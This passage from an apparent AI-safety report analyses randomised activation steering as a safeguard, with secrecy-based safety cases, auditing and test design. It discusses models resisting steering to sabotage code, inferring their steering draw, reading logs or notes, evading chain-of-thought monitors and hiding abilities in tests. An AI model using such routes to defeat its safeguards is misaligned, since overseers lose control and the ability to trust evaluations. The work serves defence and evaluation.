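This gives *p* = 1/6, so the developer should use A one time in six and B the rest of the time.

| Share of conversations with A | Against response for A | Against response for B | Against broad response | Guaranteed success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 95% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 1/6 | 85.8% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 1/2 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 45% | 40% |

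Hiding the draw now adds about 9 points to the 40% that a fixed option guarantees, instead of 27.5.

An assessor could easily miss the broad response. A model that knows the draw would not use it, because the response specialised for the drawn option works better, so tests with a known draw would never reveal it. If the assessor then tried only the two specialised responses against a random draw, the safeguard would appear to succeed 67.5% of the time.

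With more options and responses, let *S*(*i*, *r*) be the success rate of option *i* against response *r*. The developer chooses the probabilities *p*ᵢ to get the best guarantee:

max over *p* of [ min over *r* of Σ *p*ᵢ*S*(*i*, *r*) ]

If a single response limits every option to 40% or less, no choice of probabilities can guarantee more than 40%, because an average of numbers up to 40 can't exceed 40. This holds whether the pool has two options or 1,000. Randomizing helps only when no single response works against every option.

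In this game, the developer loses nothing by publishing the probabilities. The model can also randomize, using the response prepared for B one time in twelve and the broad response otherwise. This mixture holds steering to 49.2% under either option, whatever probabilities the developer uses. Keeping the probabilities secret would gain the developer nothing against a model that already had this mixture.

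### Lessons from pairs of classifiers

Research on image classifiers gives an exact condition for two options. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a system that picks one of two classifiers at random for each image. Let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be their failure rates against the best attack on each. Let *D* be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. Random choice is better than using the stronger classifier alone if and only if

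*D* > |*η*₁ − *η*₂|

and an even split then has a failure rate of ½(*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *D*).

Suppose the classifiers fail on 50% and 55% of images and *D* is 20%. An even split fails on 42.5%, which is better than either alone. If the weaker classifier instead fails on 75% and *D* is unchanged, an even split fails on 52.5%, so the developer should use only the stronger one. Adding a weak option can therefore make the draw worse, even if that option differs from the others.

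With two classifiers, one of these two policies is always best. The one-in-six draw in the steering example is an exception because steering there succeeds with some probability, whereas a change to an image either always fools a given classifier or never does.

The condition also helps to explain why one defence failed. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that some randomised classifier always outperforms a given deterministic one. Their randomised classifier reached 55% accuracy under a strong attack on a standard set of small photographs, compared with 42% for ordinary training on adversarial examples. Two research groups later broke it. According to one of them, Dbouk and Shanbhag, the second of the defence's two classifiers had no resistance to attack, so the gap between the failure rates was large.

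Making *D* large is difficult because a change that fools one classifier often fools another. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small networks to complement each other, and choosing among them at random lowered the failure rate under attack from 58% for a single network to about 53%. If five equally strong networks had no weaknesses in common, the rate could in theory fall to about 12%. *MTDeep* (2017) had already called for networks with "differential immunity", meaning that an attack on one doesn't work on the rest.

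Options may also be alike because they all work well. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied an attacker who watches a classifier's decisions and builds the best possible copy. If the defender randomly uses one classifier with probability *p* and another the rest of the time, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the copy is wrong on Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of inputs. With 10% disagreement, that is at most 5%. In their experiments with email filters, more training data made the two classifiers more accurate but reduced the benefit of switching between them, which Vorobeychik and Li attributed to the classifiers becoming more alike. A developer who keeps only the most effective steering vectors may likewise gain less from choosing among them at random.

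More recent theory is somewhat more favourable to randomness. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) conclude that randomization can be crucial in classifiers with more than two classes.

### How often to draw again

The developer also has to decide how long each draw should last. Suppose the model's best response defeats 5% of draws (24 of the 480 in the earlier example) and works every time while one of those draws is in use. Suppose also that the model receives one risky request in each of 100 conversations.

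With an independent draw for every conversation, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

With one draw for all 100 conversations, there is a 5% chance that the safeguard fails in all of them and a 95% chance that it fails in none. Frequent redraws almost always lead to a few failures. The average number of failures is five in both cases.

A harm that needs ten successes in a row, such as a long piece of sabotage spread over ten conversations, reverses the ranking. For any ten given conversations, the chance that independent draws all fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With a lasting draw, it is still 5%. Intervals in between can be worse than either extreme:

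| New draw after every | Draws in 100 conversations | At least one failure | Ten failures in a row |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| conversation | 100 | 99.4% | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| 5 conversations | 20 | 64.2% | 4.4% |
| 10 conversations | 10 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 50 conversations | 2 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 100 conversations | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Redrawing every ten conversations gives the least protection against the ten-step harm, because each draw then lasts just long enough for the harm to succeed, and the developer makes ten such draws. A developer who chose a weekly redraw as a compromise could also get the least protection if the harm takes about a week.

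The same reasoning applies within a conversation. Drawing again at every step would interrupt a harm that needs many steps, but it would give a harm that needs only one step many more chances to occur.

A lasting draw keeps the chance of any failure at 5% only if all copies of the model share it. If 100 copies each have their own lasting draw, the chance that at least one copy has a defeated draw is again 99.4%. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, propose a measure for this situation. They assume an attacker who knows everything except the random seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its random choices. They install a classifier *n* times with different seeds and measure the share of attacks that defeat at least a fraction *q* of the installations. The equivalent for steering would be based on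 the share of draws that each response defeats, which is 5% in this example.

### Attackers who keep trying

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who sends the same altered image to a randomised classifier repeatedly, gets a new random draw each time, and needs only one wrong answer. They call this weakness the Nag Factor. If the classifier labels the image correctly with probability *p* at each attempt, its chance of being right *N* times in a row is *p*ᴺ. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repetition doesn't help the attacker.

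Lucas and colleagues tested this on a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. The randomised version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same.

Several 2026 defences use fixed behaviour for similar reasons. *ADS-C* (2026) argues that an attacker can undo any randomness that changes with each query by repeating the query and combining the answers. It therefore makes the same random choices whenever an input is repeated. The drawback is that the system is always wrong on a fixed set of inputs. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also uses a deterministic version, because an attacker who knew the randomised version could repeat a query a few times and exploit the difference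 between the answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) adds that averaging repeated answers removes random variation but not a fixed distortion.

These results support a lasting draw only when the attacker can repeat an attempt and any single success matters. They don't cover harms that need a series of successes.

### Good scores that may reflect weak tests

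Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness adds any protection against a well-informed attacker. They attacked three randomised defences, first with random noise and then with fixed noise. The majority-vote defence did equally well either way once each vote used about five copies. A defence based on an energy model, which moves a noisy image towards more typical images, also did almost the same with fixed noise.

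The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns matched fully random noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of the protection remains when the noise is fixed, but the failure rate still rises from 12% to 33%, and a safety case would have to account for that increase.

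The DiffPure result may mean that a small pool of noise patterns really is harder to attack, or that the attack algorithm has trouble finding changes that work when the noise varies from step to step. Later evaluations make the second explanation more plausible. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one estimate of 45.83% for defences of this type and another of 16.8% after researchers controlled the randomness. It also says that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests.

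The computation needed for a thorough attack adds to the problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a diffusion-based defence after 100 attack steps, which took two days on two high-end graphics processors. The result was also harder to interpret because the defence's output varied, and the defended classifier sometimes misclassified images that it otherwise classified correctly.

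*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in defences for language models. A strong adaptive attack reduced the robustness of most deterministic defences to nearly zero. Defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the text still appeared to withstand more than 60% of attacks when the attacker could add 20 tokens to a prompt. According to the paper, the true figure is probably quite low, and the randomness probably prevents current attacks from finding many of the weaknesses.

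The equivalent mistake for a steered model would be to test many random draws, fail to find the broad response, and report 67.5% instead of 49.2%. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who includes randomness in a defence also evaluate a deterministic version. For steering, this means holding each draw fixed while testing it.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on secrecy

Randomized smoothing, the majority-vote defence in these experiments, is the best example of randomness that works when its distribution is public. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that it protects against any change to an image up to a certain size. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the underlying classifier would choose most often under random Gaussian noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via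 Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives the size of the largest safe change as

*R* = ½σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where σ is the noise level, *p*_A and *p*_B are the probabilities of the most common class and the runner-up under noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the safe size is 0.64. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it rises to 1.16. Changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range is a change of size 0.5. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer against all changes smaller than 0.5 for 49% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

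The proof holds even if an attacker knows the classifier, the noise level and the formula, because the protection comes from averaging over the noise rather than from hiding its distribution. A small change to the image can only slightly affect how often the classifier picks each class under noise, so a class with a large enough lead stays ahead.

Lucas and colleagues point out that the proven guarantee no longer holds if the defender reuses the same noise and the attacker knows its values. In their experiments, however, an attacker who knew the values was no more successful than one who didn't, as long as each vote used at least five copies.

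*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to make such a vote deterministic. The defender chooses several sets of random values in advance and always takes the majority answer. A developer could do the same with steering when the output is a simple decision, such as whether to allow an action. With three independent draws, the safeguard takes three runs instead of one, but a response that defeats 5% of draws defeats the majority only 0.7% of the time. If the response defeats 60% of draws, voting raises the failure rate to 65%.

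Steering has no equivalent of the smoothing guarantee, because the proof requires a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. When a model resists steering, the change comes from its own computation, and nobody has shown a useful limit on its size. A developer could perhaps prove a guarantee for small changes to a steered model's prompt, but it would protect against users who manipulate the wording, not against a model with a response to steering built into its weights.

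### Who repeats the attempt, and what they learn

An attacker on an image classifier can choose to try again. A deployed model usually can't start another conversation, but the same weights serve every conversation, so any response they contain gets a new chance each time. These repeated attempts come from ordinary use, and the developer can reduce them only by limiting how many risky requests reach the model.

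Users who want harmful help are closer to the attacker that Lucas and colleagues describe. They see every result and can regenerate an answer until they get a favourable draw. A developer could hinder this by tying the draw to the user's account, as *ADS-C* ties its random choices to the input, so that repeated attempts get the same steering. But a user who got a weak draw would then keep it, and others could open new accounts to get new draws.

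Someone attacking a classifier may see only a label after each attempt, but a steered model has the altered activations, which may reveal much more about the draw. Without memory or further training, though, the model can't carry that information into the next conversation.

*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) shows what a search algorithm's random choices would need to stay secret. It treats them like entries in a private database and requires that the algorithm's answers reveal almost nothing about any of them, so that even a user who adapts each query to the previous answers can't exploit the choices. This works because the user sees only the answers. A developer can filter a steered model's output in the same way, but can't filter the activations that reach the model, because steering works by changing them.

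How much this matters depends on whether the model can carry information from one conversation to the next. Suppose it has a 10% chance of identifying the draw in each conversation. In the two-option example without the broad response, making a new draw for each conversation keeps the guarantee at about 65%. If one draw lasts for ten conversations and the model can save notes between them, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of having identified the draw by the tenth, and the guarantee for that conversation falls to about 50%.

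## Testing a claim of secrecy in a safety case

Nobody can test a claim that a model's steering is secret until the developer specifies which facts are secret, from which model and for how long. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety claim to a given context. For a steered model, that context includes any information the model has about its steering.

### The claim as an argument

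The claim has three premises:

1. Steering keeps the rate of a harmful behaviour B below a limit *r*, as long as the model lacks the knowledge K.
2. The model lacks K when deployment begins.
3. K stays secret from the model for the period T.

If all three are true, the rate of B stays below *r* throughout T. For example, B might be sabotaging code, *r* one act of sabotage per 100 opportunities, K the draw, and T a single conversation. Another developer with the same vectors might choose the scheme as K and six months as T. That claim is much harder to support, because a scheme can leak in many more ways over six months than a draw can in one conversation.

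The first premise also requires that the tested and deployed models have the same weights and numerical precision, and run with similar tools and conversation lengths.

Developers can state assumptions such as secrecy at the start of a safety case. Anthropic opens its published sketches of safety cases with a list of assumptions about an imagined model, and notes that one of them doesn't directly affect the argument. Developers who assume secrecy need to note that the argument fails without it.

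An outside reader may notice an assumption that the developer missed. In its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists the claims that must hold for its conclusions to apply to other near-future models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. A developer could just as easily miss that its safety case depends on secrecy.

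### Evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt that an argument is sound or complete. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) cites the view of Rushby and colleagues that a systematic search for defeaters can counteract confirmation bias. For the secrecy claim, such a search might produce this list:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Possible defeaters |
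|---|---|---|
| Steering keeps B below *r* if the model lacks K | Failure rates from tests on the final weights | The tests missed a response that works against the steering. The deployed model differs from the tested one. |
| The model lacks K at the start | Training cut-off dates, searches of the training data, records of who had access to the scheme | Someone published the scheme before the cut-off. The training data include internal code or documents. The model can infer the scheme from similar published work. |
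| K stays secret during T | Access controls, records of the files that the model's tools opened, the schedule for new draws | Someone publishes the scheme and the model has a search tool. The model can read the logs. The model detects the draw in use. |

Which defeaters matter depends on K. Publication ends the secrecy of the scheme but reveals nothing about a draw made afterwards. Logs are a greater threat to the draw's secrecy, because the developer needs a record of each draw to investigate failures, and a model that helps maintain the company's software may be able to open that record. Detection in use can end the draw's secrecy in the middle of a conversation, without any leak.

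Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, considers a similar problem for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He argues that a widely deployed model will probably come across detailed descriptions of how to evade such monitoring, including research papers, so a developer who relies on it in deployment has to assume that the model has this information. Schulz is less strict about monitoring in tests before release, because the developer can control what the model reads there. By the same reasoning, the secrecy of steering is easier to defend in those tests than in a standing safeguard.

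A developer doesn't have to resolve every defeater before presenting the safety case. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, a finished case includes a record of the defeaters its authors have answered. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also lists open defeaters, sorted by the part of the argument they attack. Many of them would be fatal to an argument that rested only on what the model can't do, but they do less damage in this case because it relies mainly on control mechanisms and other safeguards. A claim of secrecy is also a claim about inability, since it assumes that the model can't use information it doesn't have. If the developer has other safeguards, a leak weakens the safety case but need not destroy it.

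### Confidence in the whole argument

Small doubts about each premise add up quickly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, an assessor needed to be about 99.3% confident in each part. Multiplying the confidences and adding up the doubts both gave this figure.

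Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the steering works on a model without K, 95% confident that the model lacks K at the start, and 90% confident that K stays secret. Multiplying these gives 84.6% confidence in all three, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 84%. Even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 85.5%, so the developer would gain more from better evidence about secrecy than from further tests of the steering.

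This 84.6% describes the support for the secrecy claim, not the safeguard's success rate. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20. The sunshine is the forecast, and the 95% describes how reliable such forecasts are. In the secrecy claim, the limit *r* is part of the forecast, and the 84.6% corresponds to the forecaster's 95%.

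Confidence in the third premise also falls as T gets longer. If the scheme has a 2% chance of leaking each month, the chance of a leak is about 6% within three months and 22% within a year.

### A test at four levels of knowledge

An assessor can find out how much the secrecy matters by running the same risky situations with models that have different amounts of information about the steering. *SoK* (2024), a study of research on adversarial examples, criticises earlier work for neglecting what the attacker knows, which makes attacks hard to reproduce and compare. The assessor therefore has to record exactly what information each test model received.

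The steering, the prompts, the tools and the length of the conversations stay the same at every level. A model without information about the steering should get neutral text as long as the documents the informed models receive, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that even filler text can change a model's answers about injected vectors.

The following results are invented. A failure is a run where the model does B despite the steering. The upper limit is the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence.

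| What the model has | Failures in 2,000 runs | Failure rate | Upper limit | Gain from secrecy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No information about the steering | 16 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 17.2 points |
| The scheme | 60 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 15.0 points |
| The scheme and the distribution | 100 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 13.0 points |
| The scheme, the distribution and the draw | 360 | 18.0% | 19.5% | – |

The gain from secrecy in each row is the failure rate with a known draw minus the rate in that row. Hiding only the draw lowers the failure rate by 13 points. Hiding the distribution as well lowers it by another 2 points, and hiding the scheme too lowers it by another 2.2. In this example, most of the protection comes from hiding the draw, which is the easiest of the three secrets to replace.

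The decision would be different if the four rates were 0.8%, 17%, 17.5% and 18%. Nearly all the protection would then depend on keeping the scheme secret, and a single leak would remove it everywhere. A test on an uninformed model gives 0.8% in both examples, so that result alone can't distinguish the two safeguards. Carlini and colleagues call protection against an attacker who is unaware of the defence an absolute bare minimum, and say it in no way suggests that the defence will withstand further attacks.

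If the rate is 5% at all four levels, secrecy may be worthless, or the test models may have failed to use the information they were given. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence on whether Claude Opus 4.6 can obscure its reasoning as limited and not based on strong elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning. In the monitoring experiments that Schulz describes, models evaded the monitor more successfully as researchers gave them more information and help, and evaded it completely after enough training.

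Schulz also warns that a model may deliberately hide an ability during a test. When he wrote, no experiment had shown that the proposed remedies worked. The failure rates of informed test models may therefore understate what an informed model could do.

A safeguard failure rate that falls as the model gets more information is a warning sign. A capable model could ignore information that doesn't help, so knowing more should never make it worse at resisting steering. If the rate does fall, the assessor should use the highest rate measured at that level of information or any lower level.

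The assessor also needs to know how often the model carries out B without steering. If the rate is 40%, the steering in the example still prevents more than half of the harmful acts when the model knows the draw, but if the rate is 18%, it prevents none.

### How many runs the test takes

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 4.9%, so 300 runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after *n* runs without a failure is roughly 3/*n* at that confidence level. If one run fails, the same 1% limit requires 473 runs.

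The runs have to resemble the situations the model will meet in deployment, and they have to be independent. Three hundred slight variations of one prompt provide much less evidence than 300 different prompts.

Measuring the gain from secrecy takes more runs than bounding a single failure rate, because the gain is the difference between two uncertain rates. In the example, with 2,000 runs at each level, the 13-point gain from hiding the draw has a 95% range of about 11 to 15 points. With 300 runs at each level, that range would be 8 to 18 points. The 2-point gain from hiding the distribution would have a range of about −1 to 5 points, so the test couldn't show whether hiding it helped.

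Setting a limit for every draw takes even more runs. With 480 draws and 300 runs for each, the developer needs 144,000. If every draw had a true failure rate just above 1%, about 23 of them would still show no failures by luck. To be 95% confident in all 480 limits at once, the developer needs 913 runs without a failure for each draw, or about 438,000 in total.

Checking each draw with 20 runs takes only 9,600 runs in total. This is certain to expose a draw that always fails, and has a 99% chance of exposing one that fails 20% of the time. But 20 runs without a failure only put an upper limit of about 14% on a draw's failure rate. A smaller pool of draws also saves runs. With 20 draws, establishing an upper limit of about 1% on each draw's failure rate takes 6,000 runs.

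However many runs the developer adds, they may never reveal a broad response that the test models didn't use.

### When an average over draws is enough

An average failure rate takes much less testing to establish. If the software makes a new draw for every test run, 300 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the average, whether there are 480 possible draws or 480 million.

But 300 random runs would include only about 223 of the 480 draws, because some come up more than once. If four of the draws always fail, the average failure rate is 0.8%, and the test has an 8% chance of missing all four. In a more extreme example from Carlini and colleagues, a system that fails once in a billion random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million tests.

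A safety case can rely on the average failure rate across draws if every conversation gets its own independent draw and neither the model nor the user can influence which draw a risky request gets. The average then determines the chance of a failure, even if some draws are much weaker than others. If a failure could cause severe harm, the average must still be very low. At an average failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 risky requests is 63%.

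The average across draws is not enough if one draw stays in use for many conversations, or if users can regenerate an answer until they get a weak draw. In either case, the assessor needs a limit on how weak any draw can be, or at least on the share of draws that are dangerously weak.

### What transparency costs

Publishing a safeguard allows outsiders to look for flaws, but it may also help an attacker. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured this second effect for image classifiers. In the experiments, an attacker designs altered images on their own model, called a surrogate, and then uses them on a target model. The only secret is whether the target has a defence.

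Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did best when their surrogate matched the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, attacks on defended targets raised the error rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points when the surrogate was defended and 2.5 points when it was not. This suggests that knowing the target has a defence would help an attacker.

Fenaux and colleagues then compared a game in which the attacker and the defender choose at the same time with one in which the attacker knows the defender's choice. Attackers who knew the choice gained an average of only 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. The paper's longer version, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), reports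 a gain of between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image set.

Secrecy probably helped so little because, on average, a defended CIFAR-10 target did better against both kinds of surrogate, so an attacker could assume that the target had a defence. Similarly, if one combination of vector, layer and strength were clearly the best choice, an attacker could assume that the defender had used it, and hiding the steering draw would help just as little.

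Fenaux and colleagues conclude that concealment can benefit the defender. Their result supports keeping some details private, but it doesn't show how much secrecy helps in steering, because the attacker in the games they study learns nothing from the target. A steered model may detect which vector, layer or strength was randomly chosen.

### Auditing a secret safeguard

An auditor can examine a secret safeguard without publishing it. METR received the full Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR assessed whether the redactions were appropriate in scope and fairly balanced against the public interest, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were convincing, and whether the redacted passages affected any of METR's substantive disagreements.

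METR found that publishing any of the five redacted passages would harm Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, although some information from one of them could be released with little harm. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. But if a developer's safety case relied on secret steering, the scheme would be central to the argument, and readers of the public version would have to trust the auditor's assessment of it.

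The developer could still publish the failure rates at all four levels of knowledge, the number of runs, the definition of B and the conditions under which the claim expires. Auditors would see the scheme, the distribution and the test transcripts. They would have to treat their working papers as possible leaks, because the developer is hiding the scheme from the model as well as from competitors.

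Few developers have committed to internal checks of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that mechanisms for independent oversight were largely absent. Seven scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The scores reflect what the policies promise, so actual practice may be better or worse. Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company in the search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. If a developer allows neither publication nor an outside audit, nobody independent can check the secrecy claim.

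### Conditional pretraining

Another option is to design steering that doesn't need to be secret. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with conditional pretraining. During its main training, the model learns to predict text from both the preceding words and a separate signal describing the next passage. The developer can later use this signal to steer the model.

Castillo and colleagues explain the idea with a model trained on text from Wikipedia and Reddit. If the model sees only the preceding text, it has to infer the source *f*, and its prediction is

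*p*(word | text) = Σ *p*(word | text, *f*) *p*(*f* | text)

Suppose a word has a probability of 10% in Wikipedia text and 60% in Reddit text. If the preceding text makes Reddit 10% likely to be the source, the word's overall probability is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. If someone adds a few Reddit-style sentences that raise the probability of Reddit to 80%, the word's probability rises to 50%. But if a separate signal sets the source to Wikipedia, the model no longer has to infer the source from the text, so the added sentences have less influence.

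The real signal uses 844 units, which Castillo and colleagues built by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with related meanings. A separate encoder processes the signal, and the part of the network that writes the text can read the result but can't alter it. To make the signal more useful, they joined pieces of different documents in the training data, so that the preceding text was a poorer guide to what came next. Their main model has about 3 billion parameters.

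They then tested how much steering survived when an attacker tried to remove a steered topic from the model's answers. When the attacker could only add text to the prompt and read the replies, the model kept 92% of its steering in one test. Two other small models, which the researchers steered with instructions in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%, but another model that they had trained to follow such instructions kept 85%.

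An opponent with access to the activations was more successful. In this test, the opponent could fit a direction for the steered topic with the same methods the researchers used to derive ordinary steering vectors, which is close to knowing the random draw. Castillo and colleagues measured how much of the steering the opponent could remove while the text kept at least 80% of its original fluency.

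| How the opponent fitted the direction | Removed from conditional pretraining | Removed from ordinary steering vectors in three other models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Difference between averages, as with contrastive pairs | 39% | 51–65% |
| Linear classifier | 15% | 24–46% |

Conditional pretraining did better in both rows, but the 39% has a 95% range of 17% to 46%, which overlaps the ranges for two of the three other models. Steering through the prompt lost only 7–17% in this test. Castillo and colleagues conclude that an attacker with this access can weaken their steering and steering added after training by about the same amount.

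The experiment tested only opponents acting from outside the model, so it doesn't show how well the design would work against a model that resists from within. It also tested steering on topics, not on harmful behaviour. But the researchers released the code and the model, and their claims don't depend on hiding how the steering works, so an assessor can repeat the tests or try stronger ones without weakening the safeguard.

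### Three standards for an assessor

Assessors can give a developer no credit for secrecy, credit for the secrecy of the draw alone, or temporary credit for the secrecy of the scheme. In the invented example, each standard leads to a different failure rate:

| Standard | Failure rate in the safety case (upper limit) | What the model may know |
|---|---:|---|
| No credit | 19.5% | Everything, including the draw |
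| Credit for the draw | 5.9% | The scheme and the distribution |
| Credit for the scheme until a set date | 1.2% until that date | Nothing about the steering |

If an assessor gives no credit for secrecy, a leak can't invalidate the safety case, and the developer can publish everything. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that once an attacker breaks through a system's obscurity, the robustness of the whole system is at risk. With steering, the model may also identify the draw without the developer noticing. However, this standard ignores the real protection that secrecy provides. If the safety case can tolerate a failure rate of 10%, the safeguard in the example fails under this standard but passes if the draw counts as a secret.

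Giving credit only for the secrecy of the draw follows Kerckhoffs's principle. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* applied this standard to an image classifier in 2020, with a public algorithm and a secret key. The best argument for the standard is that an assessor can measure how well the draw stays secret. A test model that is given the distribution but not the draw still receives the altered activations, so the 5.0% already includes any runs in which it identified the draw and used it. This holds only if the test conversations are as long as the real ones and the model has the same access to logs and notes.

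Temporary credit for the scheme's secrecy is easiest to defend if the developer fixed the model's weights before anyone designed the scheme, because the training data then can't contain a description of it. If the model also has no search tool, no memory between conversations and no access to internal documents, it can learn the scheme only by working it out or from what users write. For a short deployment under those conditions, an assessor who assumes the model fully knows the scheme may considerably overestimate the risk.

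The main objection to giving credit for secrecy is that a scheme can leak unnoticed, or a model may infer it from similar published ones. The credit should therefore end on a fixed date, or earlier if someone publishes the scheme, the developer trains the model further, or the model gets a tool that could reveal it. After that, the safety case has to use the 5.9% limit, or 19.5% if the draw is no longer secret either. If that rate is too high, the developer must either have another safeguard ready before the credit expires or stop the deployment.
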